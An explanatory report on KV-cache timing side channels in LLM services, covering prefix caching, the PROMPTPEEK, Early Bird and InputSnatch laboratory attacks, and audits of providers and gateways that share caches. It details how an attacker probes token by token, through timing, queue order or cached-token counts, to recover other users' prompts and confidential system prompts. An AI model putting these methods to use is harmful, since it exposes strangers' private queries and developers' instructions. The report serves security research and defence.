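# How serious are KV-cache timing attacks on production LLM services?

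## What does a shared prefix cache reveal, and to whom?

A large language model (LLM) service runs a model on shared machines for many customers. Most such services save computing time by storing the intermediate results for prompts they have processed in a key-value (KV) cache. They reuse these results when a later prompt begins with the same text, which usually makes the response faster. If two customers share a cache, one who gets an unexpectedly quick answer can infer that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. This is a side channel, a leak through a by-product of a computation, such as its duration. An attack that exploits this timing difference is called a KV-cache timing attack.

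### How prefix caching works

A language model reads text as tokens, pieces roughly the size of a short word, and answers a prompt in two stages. In prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and produces the first token of the answer. In decoding, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time. In both stages, each layer of the model computes a key vector and a value vector for every token. The model uses the keys to find earlier tokens relevant to a later one, and the values to draw information from them. The server keeps these vectors in memory, in the KV cache, so it doesn't have to recompute them at every step. The cache is large, roughly one megabyte per token according to Wu, Zhang and colleagues in *I Know What You Asked*.

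Prefix caching extends this reuse from one request to the next. In virtually all chat models, a token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it, so requests that begin with the same tokens can share those entries. Wu and colleagues give two examples. In "How do you do?" the two occurrences of "do" have different entries because different words come before them. In "I enjoy coding" and "I enjoy debugging" the entries for "I" and "enjoy" are identical, so a server that has processed one sentence can reuse them for the other. The match ends at the first differing token, because every later token then has different text before it. "Translate this sentence into English" therefore shares no entries with "Help me translate this sentence into English", although most of the words are the same.

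To find matches quickly, the open-source serving engine vLLM cuts a prompt into blocks of tokens and gives each block a hash, a short fingerprint. As vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* sets out, the hash covers the block's own tokens and the hash of the block before it. Writing $b_j$ for the tokens of block $j$ and $H$ for the hash function,

$$h_0 = H(b_0), \qquad h_j = H(h_{j-1}, b_j).$$

Two prompts with the same hash at block $j$ therefore match from the first token through the end of that block. The engine caches only full blocks, so with blocks of four tokens, a prompt that shares its first ten tokens with an earlier one reuses eight. SGLang, another open-source engine, keeps its entries in a tree and can match prefixes to the exact token. Commercial providers publish less about their internals, but they state minimum lengths. OpenAI caches prefixes of at least 1,024 tokens on its recent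 models, and Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists minimums from 512 to 4,096 tokens, depending on the model.

A cache hit shortens prefill but not decoding, so the saving shows up in the time to first token (TTFT), the delay between sending a request and receiving the first token back. If the server finds the first 2,000 tokens of a 2,100-token prompt in the cache, it has to process only the remaining 100 before it can start answering. *Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) measured a TTFT of 149.6 milliseconds without the cache and 32.8 with it, for a shared prefix of 2,119 tokens and a fairly small model on an Nvidia A100. The saving is larger for long prompts: Anthropic's *Prompt caching with Claude*, which dates from the Claude 3.5 generation, reports 11.5 seconds without caching and 2.4 with it for a 100,000-token prompt. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou et al., 2026) found that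 the gap grows with the length of the shared prefix and the size of the model, and that it disappears on a busy server, where queueing delays mask it.

### The clock and the bill

One of the two ways a customer can detect a cache hit is to time the response. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li et al., 2025) did this by limiting each answer to a single token, so that the total response time equaled the time to first token (TTFT). Anyone with an ordinary account can do the same.

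The other way is to read the usage data. Providers charge less for input they read from the cache (OpenAI discounts it by up to 95 percent), so many of them report with each answer how many input tokens got the lower rate. OpenAI calls this count `cached_tokens`, and Anthropic calls it `cache_read_input_tokens`. The count is an integer that network delay does not affect.

Only the first method is a timing attack, but the strongest evidence from live services rests on the second. In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) recovered a short planted text through a production gateway, a service that forwards many customers' requests to model providers. They used the cached-token count, so they didn't have to build a classifier for noisy network timings. Their experiment is good evidence that a shared cache can leak text, but it leaves open whether anyone could have recovered the text by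 measuring response times.

The count and response times do not always agree. On DeepSeek's service, Gu and colleagues could see from the count that they were producing hits, but they found no statistically significant difference in response times. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) reports that at the provider Groq, the count confirmed that caching worked, but requests primed to hit took 0.77 seconds on average, compared with 0.46 for misses. An attacker who assumed that faster responses were cached would have mistaken hits for misses and misses for hits. At Fireworks, which Fahey reached through the gateway OpenRouter, response times showed cache sharing between accounts, but the count did not.

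Pricing may explain part of this. OpenAI cautions that the lifetime it promises for a cache entry governs eligibility for the cached price, and does not guarantee that a request will reuse stored vectors or run faster. The cached-token count on such a service is therefore a billing record that usually, but not always, reflects what the hardware did. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) describes a defence that delays responses to suspicious requests until they look like cache misses, but it explicitly excludes token-count leakage. A provider that added this delay but kept reporting cached-token counts across customers would close only the timing channel, which is the noisier of the two.

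### Alice, Bob and one cached prompt

Suppose Alice and Bob are unrelated customers of the same service who share a cache. Alice sends a long prompt. The server finds no match, so it computes everything and stores the result. A minute later, Bob sends a prompt with the same beginning. His answer starts quickly, or his usage data show, say, 1,408 cached tokens. He then sends an equally long prompt with an unrelated beginning. This answer starts slowly and the count is zero, which shows that not every prompt on this service looks cached. Since Bob had never sent the first text before, he can conclude that somebody else had.

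Sun and colleagues use four requests to test whether one customer can reuse a cache entry that another created. Alice sends a prompt P, Bob sends P, Alice sends P again, and Bob sends an unrelated prompt P′. If the cached-token counts are [0, h, h, 0], where h is positive, Bob has reused Alice's entry. If they are [0, 0, h, 0], he has not. Alice's repeat checks that the server stored a usable entry; if it misses, the researchers record the trial as inconclusive. They generate P from new random text for each trial, so it is practically impossible that a third customer happened to send it.

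A real attacker has less information. Bob does not control what Alice sends or when. A miss could mean that she never sent the text, that the service keeps their caches separate, that the entry expired, or that his request went to a different machine. He also cannot simply repeat the measurement. Gu and colleagues point out that a probe puts its own text into the cache, so a second probe may hit only because of the first.

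From a hit, Bob learns only that someone in the same cache domain sent the text within the entry's lifetime, not that it was Alice. The cache domain is the set of requests that the provider allows to reuse one another's entries. Gu and colleagues distinguish three sizes: one user, one organisation, or every customer of the service. If each user has a separate cache, an attacker can't use it to spy on anyone else. If the cache is shared within an organisation, the attacker needs to send requests through that organisation's account, but doesn't have to work there. Many applications send all their users' requests to the provider under the developer's single key, and *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024) includes an attacker who just signs up as a user of such an application. OpenAI acknowledges the problem, which it calls "cache-hit probing", and suggests that developers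 give each customer a separate cache key to help prevent it. If all customers share a cache, anyone with an account on the service can attempt the attack.

The anonymity protects Alice less when fewer customers share her cache domain. A hit in a domain of five customers leaves far fewer possible senders than a hit in a domain of a million, a point Sun and colleagues make about small gateways' credential pools. An attacker may also be able to identify the sender from the text, since few people outside the firm that wrote a confidential set of instructions are likely to be sending it.

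### Confirming a text and reading one

Bob carried out a membership test. He already had the text and learned only that somebody had recently used it. How useful that is depends entirely on the text. Sun and colleagues mention a confidential system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before each user's message), where a hit shows that the prompt is in production use. If a document is claimed to be a leaked prompt, a hit helps to establish whether the leak is genuine. For a particular contract or report, a hit shows that somebody in the domain is having a model process it.

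Addagada describes a more troubling use. Business applications often wrap each request in a fixed template, such as one asking for an account's transactions in a given month. An attacker who knows the template can try a list of account numbers in it and learn which customers the application served, and when. In theory, each number takes one request if the timing signal is free of errors. Even if the attack takes more requests in practice, the list of people a bank or clinic serves is sensitive in itself.

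In token-by-token recovery, a more ambitious attack, the attacker knows only how a prompt begins and wants the rest. He appends a candidate for the next token, sends the result, and checks whether the cached match is one token longer. If it is, he keeps that token and starts on the next. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the victim's prompt starts "Imagine you are an IT expert" and the attacker has reached "Imagine you are". He uses a language model on his own computer to generate the candidates "a", "an" and "the", and the probe with "an" matches.

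The search is feasible because the attacker can guess one token at a time. With a vocabulary of V tokens and L unknown positions, this takes at most V × L candidates, while guessing the whole text at once could take V to the power L. But the attacker must be able to detect when a match grows by a single token. If the cache matches only in blocks of sixteen, the attacker has to guess sixteen tokens together, which Addagada calculates as about 10⁸³ combinations for a vocabulary of 152,000. An attacker who succeeds recovers text they had never seen, such as a stranger's medical question or a competitor's instructions to its model.

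Many realistic cases lie between the two. Pennas and colleagues imagine a customer-support application whose prompts open with a fixed instruction, followed by the customer's name and account number. An attacker who knows the instruction only has to guess the name and account number. Each guess is a membership test, and enough guesses can recover both fields. Because a match always runs from the first token, the attacker must get the name right before learning anything about the account number.

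These differences make attacks hard to compare by success rate. Reported success rates for laboratory attacks reach 100 percent, but Addagada notes that the rates measure different things unless the attackers had the same goal and the same starting knowledge.

### Five requirements

To read another customer's prompt on a deployed service, an attacker needs all of the following.

1. A shared cache domain. The provider, or a gateway in front of it, must let the attacker's requests reuse the victim's entries.
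2. The right replica. Large services run several copies of a model, often each with its own cache. OpenAI keeps cached states on individual machines, and a request can reuse one only if it reaches a machine that holds it.
3. An entry that the server has not yet evicted. Anthropic keeps entries for five minutes after their last use by default; OpenAI sets a minimum of 30 minutes on recent models.
4. A readable signal. The clock or the count must separate a hit from a miss. For recovery it must also separate a match from one that is a single token longer, in spite of the entries that the attacker's own probes leave behind.
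5. A candidate list that contains the truth. An attacker who never tries the right continuation never sees it match.

Sun and colleagues use a similar list and add a budget for probes, since probes cost money and providers limit how many a customer may send.

Recovery stops if any of the five conditions fails, and all five must hold through a long series of probes, each building on the last. If the attacker identifies each token correctly 99 percent of the time, independently, and never corrects a mistake, his chance of recovering 100 tokens without an error is about 37 percent.

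A membership test requires much less than recovering a prompt. The attacker already has the one candidate text to test, and only one probe has to reach the right cache domain and replica while the entry is still there. The timing signal only has to distinguish a match of perhaps a thousand tokens from no match at all. A service can therefore be vulnerable to membership tests even when attackers cannot recover prompts from it. Gu and colleagues found roughly this in 2024. They detected caches shared among all customers at seven providers, but could not reliably detect one additional cached token or practically extract anyone's prompt.

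## What did the laboratory attacks recover, and what did their test beds assume?

In 2024 and 2025, three research groups showed that an attacker can use a shared prefix cache to recover text from other people's prompts. Each group ran its own server and played both victim and attacker. Their reported success rates measure different things. PROMPTPEEK recovered at least part of 95 to 99 percent of prompts, Early Bird had an 89 percent success rate for single tokens, and InputSnatch had a 62 percent success rate for one field of a medical form.

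### PROMPTPEEK: the order of the queue

In PROMPTPEEK, which Wu and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, the attacker observes the order in which his answers come back, not how long each one takes. The signal comes from SGLang's scheduler, although Addagada describes PROMPTPEEK as an attack on response times.

A busy server queues the requests it can't process immediately. The SGLang server that Wu and colleagues attacked sorted this queue by longest prefix match, so the request with the most tokens already in the cache went first. One extra cached token was enough to move a request ahead of its neighbours.

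In the earlier example, the victim has sent "Imagine you are an IT expert" and the attacker has recovered "Imagine you are". The attacker picks a token that almost certainly does not come next, such as "%", and sends enough copies of "Imagine you are %" to fill the server and start a queue. He then sends one request for each candidate, ending in "a", "an" and "the", followed by a second set of fillers. Once the server has processed the first fillers, their text is in the cache, so every waiting filler matches four cached tokens. The request ending in "an" also matches four, because the victim's prompt is cached, while "a" and "the" match only three. The server handles requests with equal matches in order of arrival, so the answer for "an" comes back before the second set of fillers and the other two come back after it. If all the candidates come back after the second set of fillers, none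 of them was right.

PROMPTPEEK uses the order in which the server handles requests to tell whether a guess matches cached text, so the attacker doesn't need to measure milliseconds. This requires a scheduler that serves requests with the longest cached prefix first. SGLang's default has changed since the attack, and its documentation now lists first come, first served as the default and longest prefix match as an option. Under the new default, the queue order doesn't depend on the cache, so it gives PROMPTPEEK no signal.

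Wu and colleagues tested their attack on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model running on one Nvidia A100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. The server processed at most 16 requests at a time. The attacker used the same model to generate his guesses, but he needs only a model with the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), which is usually public.

An attacker who knew the prompt's template and wanted the user's input succeeded 99 percent of the time. The rate was 98 percent for one who knew the input and wanted the template, and 95 percent for one who knew neither. These rates count partial recovery as success. The share of text recovered was 99 percent for inputs, 91 percent for templates and 81 percent for whole prompts. The two measures differ most for prompts from PromptBase, an online marketplace, which contain odd formatting, emojis and typos that are hard to guess.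 With no background knowledge, the attacker recovered 56 of these 180 prompts in full, 102 in part and 22 not at all, which counts as a success rate of 87 percent.

Over 90 percent of tokens took fewer than ten guesses to recover. Names and other rare words accounted for most of the guesses. The token "Frank", from a question about the Frankish Kingdom, took 4,093 guesses when the attacker knew nothing about the prompt and 24 when he had some background. When he knew the template of a request for a fitness plan, he recovered the user's gender, age, weight and height in 60 guesses. But when a user had asked for a translation of a Turkish sentence, he had not recovered even the sentence's first token after 1,200 guesses.

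The attack took an average of 948 to 4,843 guesses per prompt, depending on the type of prompt and what the attacker knew. These figures exclude the fillers, which must outnumber the server's batch limit on each side of the candidates, so this set-up needs at least 34 in total. In the tests behind the success rates, the attacker sent candidates one at a time, so 948 guesses would require about 33,000 requests. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues sent 50 candidates together, which reduces the overhead to less than one filler per guess but wastes some guesses.

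The success rates also come from a server with only one user besides the attacker. A separate experiment tested load with between one and 1,000 simulated users, each sending 40 requests every three hours, a rate taken from OpenAI's limit for GPT-4. The average length of the extracted prompts held steady up to about 200 users and then fell sharply, because other users' prompts filled the GPU's memory and the server evicted the target prompt sooner. At that rate, 200 users are a light load, sending less than one request per second in total.

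Memory mattered for the same reason. With 200 users, the attacker recovered less once the researchers limited the GPU to under 70 gigabytes of memory. Against a Llama 3 model with much smaller cache entries, the attacker fully recovered all 153 prompts in one collection, regardless of prior knowledge. A provider that moves old entries to ordinary memory or disk instead of deleting them would also give an attacker more time.

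The attacker first empties the cache so that he starts with as much free memory as possible. He sends long, unrelated requests until the server runs out of space and discards everything it isn't working on. Then he waits for new prompts to arrive and targets one of them, but he can't choose whose. In the slides for their talk, Wu and colleagues instead clear the cache with SGLang's own command, which a provider is unlikely to offer its customers.

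### Early Bird: half a millisecond per token

Early Bird is a timing attack in the strict sense, and it does not depend on how the server orders its queue. Song and colleagues estimate the size of the signal from the hardware. Processing one token takes about two arithmetic operations per model parameter, and an A100 can perform at most 312 trillion operations per second. For a model with 7 billion parameters, a cache miss on a single token therefore costs about

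$$\frac{2 \times 7 \times 10^{9}}{312 \times 10^{12}}\ \text{seconds} \approx 0.045\ \text{milliseconds}.$$

Loading a token's stored vectors takes less than a thousandth of a millisecond, so a cache hit saves nearly all the time needed to compute them. With 70 billion parameters, the saving is ten times as large, about 0.45 milliseconds, and the attacker has to detect that difference in the response time.

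The main experiment used a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, compressed to four bits per parameter, on a server with two A100 GPUs. The attacker was on the same local network. To correct for drift in the server's speed, the attacker compared each guess with a request that was sure to miss the cache, sent at almost the same time. With one sample per token, the classifier recognised 88 percent of hits and mistook 10 percent of misses for hits. With ten samples per token and a majority vote, it recognised 99 percent of hits and mistook 0.3 percent of misses for hits.

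Prompt recovery requires a low false positive rate (FPR), because most guesses are wrong and the classifier could mistakenly accept any of them. If errors are independent, a classifier with an FPR of 0.10 will accept at least one of ten wrong tokens about 65 percent of the time. With an FPR of 0.003, the chance is about 3 percent. After a false positive, the attacker builds all later guesses on a wrong prefix.

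Each probe leaves its own text in the cache, which complicates taking ten samples. The attacker in Early Bird therefore clears the cache before he measures, by sending 15 unrelated requests of about 200 tokens each, which takes about five seconds. This also removes the victim's text, but he can restore it because his target is the system prompt of a chatbot he uses himself. The chatbot places this prompt before every message, so any message he sends stores it again. He could not clear the cache between samples if his target were another user's one-off question, because he would have no way to restore it.

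The attacker also needs to bypass the chatbot, because a guess at the system prompt has to begin at the first token, and anything he types into the chatbot comes after the system prompt. The researchers built their chatbot with FastChat, a framework that also lets users send text directly to the model server, and the attacker sent his guesses that way. If an application accepts only ordinary messages, he would need separate access to the underlying model service, and that service would have to share its cache between him and the application.

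Song and colleagues drew 200 target prompts from a public collection of more than 350,000 synthetic system prompts. They used the rest to train the model that proposed the attacker's guesses, so it was trained on a great deal of text in the same style as the targets. The attacker gave up on a token after 80 attempts. The attack recovered tokens with 89.0 percent accuracy, using an average of 5.57 guesses and 111.46 queries per recovered token.

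The demonstration page for the attack, *Cache Sharing in LLM serving system*, makes clear that the 89 percent refers to predicting a single token. It does not mean that the attacker recovered 89 percent of the text, because a failure at one token stops the search. If each token has an independent 89 percent chance of success, the expected number of tokens before the first failure is only

$$\frac{0.89}{1 - 0.89} \approx 8.$$

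The attacker recovered an average of at most a little over eight tokens per prompt, or roughly half a sentence, across all 200 prompts. The average was 11.58 tokens for the best 100 prompts and 17.9 for the best 50, which implies about five tokens for those ranked 51 to 100. The average for the bottom 100 cannot have been higher than that.

The longest recovery was 81 tokens from the instructions of a travel-planning assistant. These covered what information the assistant should collect from the user and what each itinerary should include, which is a substantial part of a short system prompt. The recovery took 513 guesses and 10,260 queries, or exactly 20 queries per guess, with ten for the guess and ten for the comparison. The total therefore appears to leave out the requests that cleared the cache and restored the system prompt. If each of the ten samples per guess needed its own five-second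 clearing, this recovery would have taken about seven hours.

A better predictor would improve these results. Song and colleagues attribute the short recoveries to their predictor, an 8-billion-parameter model they trained for a few hours on one GPU, and not to the timing classifier. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *OptiLeak* that earlier studies understate the risk because the attacks they report are inefficient, and they use reinforcement learning to train a more efficient predictor. The half-sentence average comes from one predictor and one query limit, and an attacker with a current model may well recover more.

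### InputSnatch: filling in a form

Both of these attacks used SGLang, which can detect a match of one additional token. *InputSnatch* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2024) attacked vLLM, which caches text in blocks of 16 tokens. An attacker is unlikely to guess 16 tokens of free text at once, so the researchers chose a target with much less to guess, a medical consultation service that inserts six fields into a fixed prompt: age, gender, disease history, symptoms, duration and main complaint.

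The attacker knows the fixed prompt and guesses the fields in order, putting random text in the later fields until the current one matches. The form's layout makes this easier because the service pads disease history and symptoms to 100 characters and neighbouring fields begin more than one block apart, so each correct guess adds matching blocks. If a short field shared its only block with the next field, the attacker would have to guess both together.

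The test bed was a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model running on eight Nvidia A40 GPUs. The attacker and simulated users reached it through a local interface. After 600 practice measurements, the attacker could tell from the response time how many blocks of a 1,600-token prompt had matched, with 87.13 percent accuracy. The attacker almost never misjudged whether a whole field had matched, because a field is longer than the typical error in the block count.

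To generate guesses, Zheng and colleagues extracted 16,276 patient records from a public set of real conversations with doctors. They tested four methods on 200 records held back from this set and 200 that ChatGPT had written. They ran each method first without limits, then under more realistic conditions that limited it to five minutes per attack, 5,000 requests per minute and a 250,000-token cache. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, first without limits and then with them.

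| Guessing method | Disease history | Symptoms | Whole form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws based on the training records | 60.0 / 45.5 | 23.5 / 9.0 | 22.0 / 8.0 |
| Naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier | 59.0 / 54.0 | 27.5 / 13.5 | 26.5 / 12.5 |
| Word probabilities | 67.5 / 62.0 | 53.75 / 12.5 | 49.0 / 9.5 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 54.0 / 0 | 18.0 / 0 | 10.0 / 0 |

The 62 percent success rate that later papers quote is the best result under the limits and covers only disease history. The paper's introduction pairs it with 13.5 percent for symptoms, but that figure comes from a different guessing method. Under the same limits, no method recovered more than 12.5 percent of complete forms. Even random draws found the disease history 45.5 percent of the time, so much of the success comes from knowing which illnesses people commonly ask about. Without limits, the method based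 on word probabilities recovered 49 percent of complete forms, but it averaged more than 500,000 attempts and almost 22 hours per form, longer than most cache entries would survive.

Zheng and colleagues also acknowledge that their attacker cannot tell whose form he has recovered, which they consider a serious limitation in practice. Their higher success rates, up to 100 percent for legal questions, are for attacks on semantic caching, in which a service reuses a finished answer for a question with a similar meaning, so those rates don't measure how well attacks on KV caches work.

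### What the test beds granted

All three groups put the attacker and the victim on the same server, so every probe reached the right cache. Their success rates therefore don't measure how often an attacker would reach the right replica of a large service. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this setup is the main difference between their experiments and a public cloud, and leave the issue to future work.

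The networks were also local. Song and colleagues suggest that an attacker on the internet could average out the extra noise with more trials, but in Early Bird every additional trial requires clearing the cache again. Clearing may also be harder on other servers. Song and colleagues cleared the cache with 15 requests containing only about 3,000 tokens, while the server in InputSnatch had room for 250,000. None of the groups measured how load affects the reliability of a timing signal. Abu Bakar (2026) warns in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* that measurements on a quiet system can overestimate that reliability.

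The assumption about cache granularity has held up better, at least for SGLang, which still uses a default page size of one token, as Early Bird requires. vLLM's default is 16 tokens, and according to Addagada, version 0.26.0 no longer allows one-token blocks. Even slightly larger blocks make recovery harder. When Song and colleagues simulated a cache that shares text only in units of four tokens, the recovery rate fell from 91.5 to 49.0 percent. Larger blocks give less protection to a form like the one in InputSnatch, because the attacker already knows most of the text in each block.

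Some real deployments resemble these test beds. A company that runs a single SGLang server for its staff comes close to the conditions of Early Bird, and Song and colleagues had such in-house services in mind. For a large commercial service, the published rates describe only what an attacker could achieve after meeting the conditions that the researchers supplied in advance:

| What the attacker had | PROMPTPEEK, Wu and colleagues | Early Bird, Song and colleagues | InputSnatch, Zheng and colleagues |
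|---|---|---|---|
| Replicas | One, on a single A100 | One server with two A100s | One, on eight A40s |
| Network | Local | Local, assumed stable | Local interface |
| Load | One simulated user for the success rates; up to 1,000 in a separate test | No competing traffic described | Simulated users on the same machine |
| Scheduling policy | Longest prefix match, which the attack requires | Attack works with any policy | Attack works with any policy |
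| Cache granularity | One token | One token | 16 tokens |
| Prior knowledge | Template, input or neither; same model as the server | Large training set in the same style as the targets | Full template with padded fields; similar patient records |
| Control over the cache | Could empty it before choosing a target | Could empty it and restore the target at will | No clearing; a five-minute window in the limited tests |

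## Do customers of today's commercial services share a cache?

Customers who buy directly from a large model provider mostly no longer share a cache with strangers. But those who reach the same models through a gateway often do, because the provider sees all of the gateway's traffic as coming from one account.

### Seventeen services in autumn 2024

In September and early October 2024, Gu and colleagues tested 17 providers to find out which ones cached prompts, whether or not they had announced it, and who shared each cache. The providers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and about a dozen companies that mainly host other firms' models.

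The researchers could not look inside the services, so they compared response times for two kinds of request. To produce a cache miss, an "attacker" account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, each its own token, which nobody could plausibly have sent before. To try to produce a hit, a "victim" account first sent a random prompt between one and 25 times, and the attacker then sent a prompt with the same first 95 percent and a different ending. The researchers collected 250 response times of each kind, in random order. If the two accounts do not share a cache, all of the attacker's requests are misses, and the two sets of response times should look alike.

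They compared the sets with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Write $F_{\text{hit}}(t)$ for the share of primed requests that the service answered within time $t$, and $F_{\text{miss}}(t)$ for the same share of unprimed ones. The test takes the largest lead that the primed requests have at any point,

$$D = \max_t \left[ F_{\text{hit}}(t) - F_{\text{miss}}(t) \right],$$

and asks how often chance alone would produce a lead that large. Gu and colleagues declared a cache only if the answer was less than once in a hundred million tests. With 250 times in each set, the chance is roughly $e^{-250D^2}$, so the lead has to reach about 27 percentage points.

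Such a strict threshold makes a positive result close to certain, but it leaves room for false negatives. If fewer than about a quarter of the primed requests actually hit the cache, the lead would usually fall short however fast those hits were. DeepSeek, where hits were no faster than misses, is a false negative of another kind. (It promised a separate cache for each user, and its cached-token counts bore that out.)

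The researchers ran the test first with one account in both roles, then with two users in the same organisation, then with two unrelated customers. They detected caching at eight of the 17 providers. Unrelated customers shared the cache at seven of those eight, all except Anthropic.

Five of the seven services (Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, Perplexity and Replicate) shared the cache of a small open-weight Llama chat model between strangers. The other two, OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure, did so with an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for uses such as search. OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o mini shared its cache only within an organisation. The audit found no proprietary chat model that shared its cache between strangers, but it tested only the cheapest recent chat model from each company that had its own. The embedding result still matters because companies use these models to index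 confidential documents.

In October 2024 Gu and colleagues told all eight providers what they had found and gave them 60 days before publication. At least five made changes, including ending cache sharing between organisations and correcting documentation. The researchers identify only one repair by name, the one to OpenAI's embedding model. They did not count sharing within an organisation as a vulnerability, because OpenAI and Anthropic documented it and an organisation chooses its own members.

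### What the providers promise now

According to OpenAI's current documentation, requests can share cache entries only within the same organisation and processing region. An organisation here is a billing account with its members, and requests from its different projects can share entries.

On its own API, as well as on Claude Platform on AWS and Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic keeps a separate cache for each workspace, which is a subdivision that an organisation can create for itself. On Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of the service, Anthropic promises separation only between organisations. If a company moves teams that had separate workspaces on Anthropic's API to Bedrock, those teams could therefore end up sharing a cache.

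Google's documented policy is to keep Gemini caches separate for each project, according to a survey of provider interfaces by Sun and colleagues. When they tested Gemini's automatic cache, they found no case of one customer reading another's entries.

A documented cache boundary does not always hold on every endpoint. When OpenAI announced prompt caching, it stated that organisations would not share caches. The 2024 audit confirmed this for GPT-4o mini, but the embedding model's cache was shared among all users. The promises also cover only separation between accounts, and one account can serve many customers. If a thousand unrelated people send their prompts through a single organisation, they can all share a cache without the provider breaking its promise.

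### CacheProbe: the same providers with and without a gateway

Ryan Fahey, of Northeastern University, tested whether customers share a cache on OpenRouter between 12 November and 8 December 2025. OpenRouter forwards customers' requests under its own credentials by default, but customers can supply their own, a mode called bring your own key (BYOK).

Fahey tested one model each from Groq, Fireworks and OpenAI, all of which stated in their documentation that organisations do not share caches. He compared three routes to each provider: direct access, OpenRouter's default, and OpenRouter with BYOK. On each route he tested one account in both roles and then two separate accounts.

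Fahey collected 250 sample pairs for each of the 18 combinations. For each pair, Fahey sent a random prompt to measure a miss, had the victim account send a different prompt, and then probed for the victim's prompt from the attacker's account. Prompts were 4,096 tokens long, and the probe matched the first 3,891 tokens of the victim's prompt. Alternating between misses and hits meant that a slow period on the network would affect both.

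He counted a cache as shared if either of two tests showed sharing. The timing test used the same threshold as the 2024 audit. The other test required the reported cached-token count to exceed 90 percent of the shared prefix in more than half of the primed requests. His results for sharing between separate accounts follow.

| Provider | Direct access | OpenRouter, default credentials | OpenRouter, BYOK |
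|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | No reuse | Reuse in 100% of probes, by cached-token count | No reuse |
| Fireworks | No reuse | Reuse by timing (p = 4 × 10⁻¹⁵) | No reuse |
| OpenAI | No reuse | Reuse in 4.8% of probes, by cached-token count | No reuse |

The direct results are fairly convincing, because on all three services Fahey could detect reuse when one account played both roles. Fireworks is the most informative case because unrelated customers shared its cache in 2024, but a similar test a year later found no sharing between accounts. Groq's results were faintly suspicious because primed requests were faster on average (0.29 seconds against 0.43), but the difference was far from the threshold and the usage data showed no cached tokens. Groq did report cached tokens when an account reused its own entries, so sharing between accounts should have appeared in that data too.

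OpenAI's 4.8 percent amounts to 12 hits in 250 probes. This is well under Fahey's cut-off of one half, and he describes it as minor leakage. He is right to count it, because the prompts were random letters and even one long match between accounts is practically impossible by coincidence. When a single OpenRouter account probed for its own prompts, more than half of the probes hit, so something on this route was keeping most of the two accounts' requests apart, though not reliably.

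Timing alone would have given a much more reassuring picture. For Groq and OpenAI, the usage data showed reuse in eight of the twelve combinations, counting the OpenAI case with a 4.8 percent hit rate. The difference in response times reached Fahey's significance threshold in only one of the eight, where hits were slower than misses. Through OpenRouter, every Groq probe for another customer's prompt hit the cache, but the average response time fell only from 0.40 to 0.37 seconds, which was not significant. In the OpenAI case, the timing test had almost no chance of detecting reuse. If 4.8 percent of requests hit, the primed set can lead by only about five percentage points, apart from sampling noise, even on a perfectly steady network.

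Timing measurements alone would have missed cache sharing at two of the three providers on OpenRouter's default route, so some services that passed the timing-only audit in 2024 may also have been sharing caches.

### KeyPooling: which identity reaches the provider?

Fahey concluded that OpenRouter's shared credentials caused the reuse. His comparison supports this but cannot prove it, because switching to BYOK may also change which capacity serves a request and how the request is scheduled and routed. Sun and colleagues later varied these factors separately in experiments they published in August 2026.

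They first tested five open-source gateways that they ran themselves: NewAPI, uni-api, MetaAPI, LiteLLM and Sub2API. Each gateway served two customers through one provider credential. They sent the four requests from the Alice and Bob example, where a result of [0, h, h, 0] means that Bob read a cache entry Alice had created.

All five gateways failed. Each returned [0, 1408, 1408, 0] with OpenAI behind it and [0, h, h, 0] with Anthropic behind it, where h was between 1,066 and 1,074. In the OpenAI runs, a recorder between the gateway and the provider captured four separate requests and four different answers, so the gateways were not replaying a stored answer. Anthropic's API caches a prompt only if caching is enabled in the request, so on that route only customers who turn caching on are exposed.

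The researchers had deliberately put both customers on one credential, so they also read the source code to see what the gateways do by default. All five choose credentials by model, group, provider or route, not by customer, and spread requests over whatever credentials can serve them. Three of the five choose again for every request, so one customer's prompts gradually end up in the cache of every credential the operator owns, and buying more credentials spreads them further. An operator can tie each customer to a separate credential, but has to do so by hand for each customer and stop failed requests from falling back to another customer's credential.

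Several experiments changed one thing at a time. On NewAPI and LiteLLM, giving the two customers credentials from separate provider accounts changed the result from [0, 1408, 1408, 0] to [0, 0, 1408, 0]. Alice could still reuse her own cache entry, but Bob no longer could. When the gateway chose from a pool of two credentials, Bob read Alice's entry in all three trials where it happened to pick the same credential for both customers, and in none of the three where it picked different ones.

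Sun and colleagues reached one service, which they call Provider A, without a gateway. There they also varied the namespace, a label in the request that groups it with others for caching. In 15 trials run in random order, Bob read Alice's entry in all five where the account and namespace were both the same, in none of the five where the account differed, and in none of the five where the namespace differed. A five-to-zero split between two groups this small would occur by chance about 0.8 percent of the time.

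A customer's login at the gateway therefore gives no protection by itself. Whether customers share a cache depends on the account and label on the request when it reaches the provider, and these can vary within one product. Sub2API passed on a shared label for OpenAI-style requests, and Bob read Alice's cache entry. For Grok models, the same build derived a separate label for each customer, and Bob could not read her entry. When one gateway forwards to another, the second can also overwrite a label that the first set correctly.

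#### OpenRouter and other live gateways

On one OpenRouter route, Bob read Alice's entry in all five trials with the default credentials and in none of five when each used their own provider key (BYOK). Alice could reuse her own entry in all five BYOK trials, so caching was working. The default result can't be explained by the provider sharing one cache among all its customers, as seven providers did in 2024, because Bob would then have read Alice's entry with BYOK too. Five trials alone would be compatible with sharing in up to about half of BYOK attempts, but Fahey's 250 probes per provider support the same conclusion.

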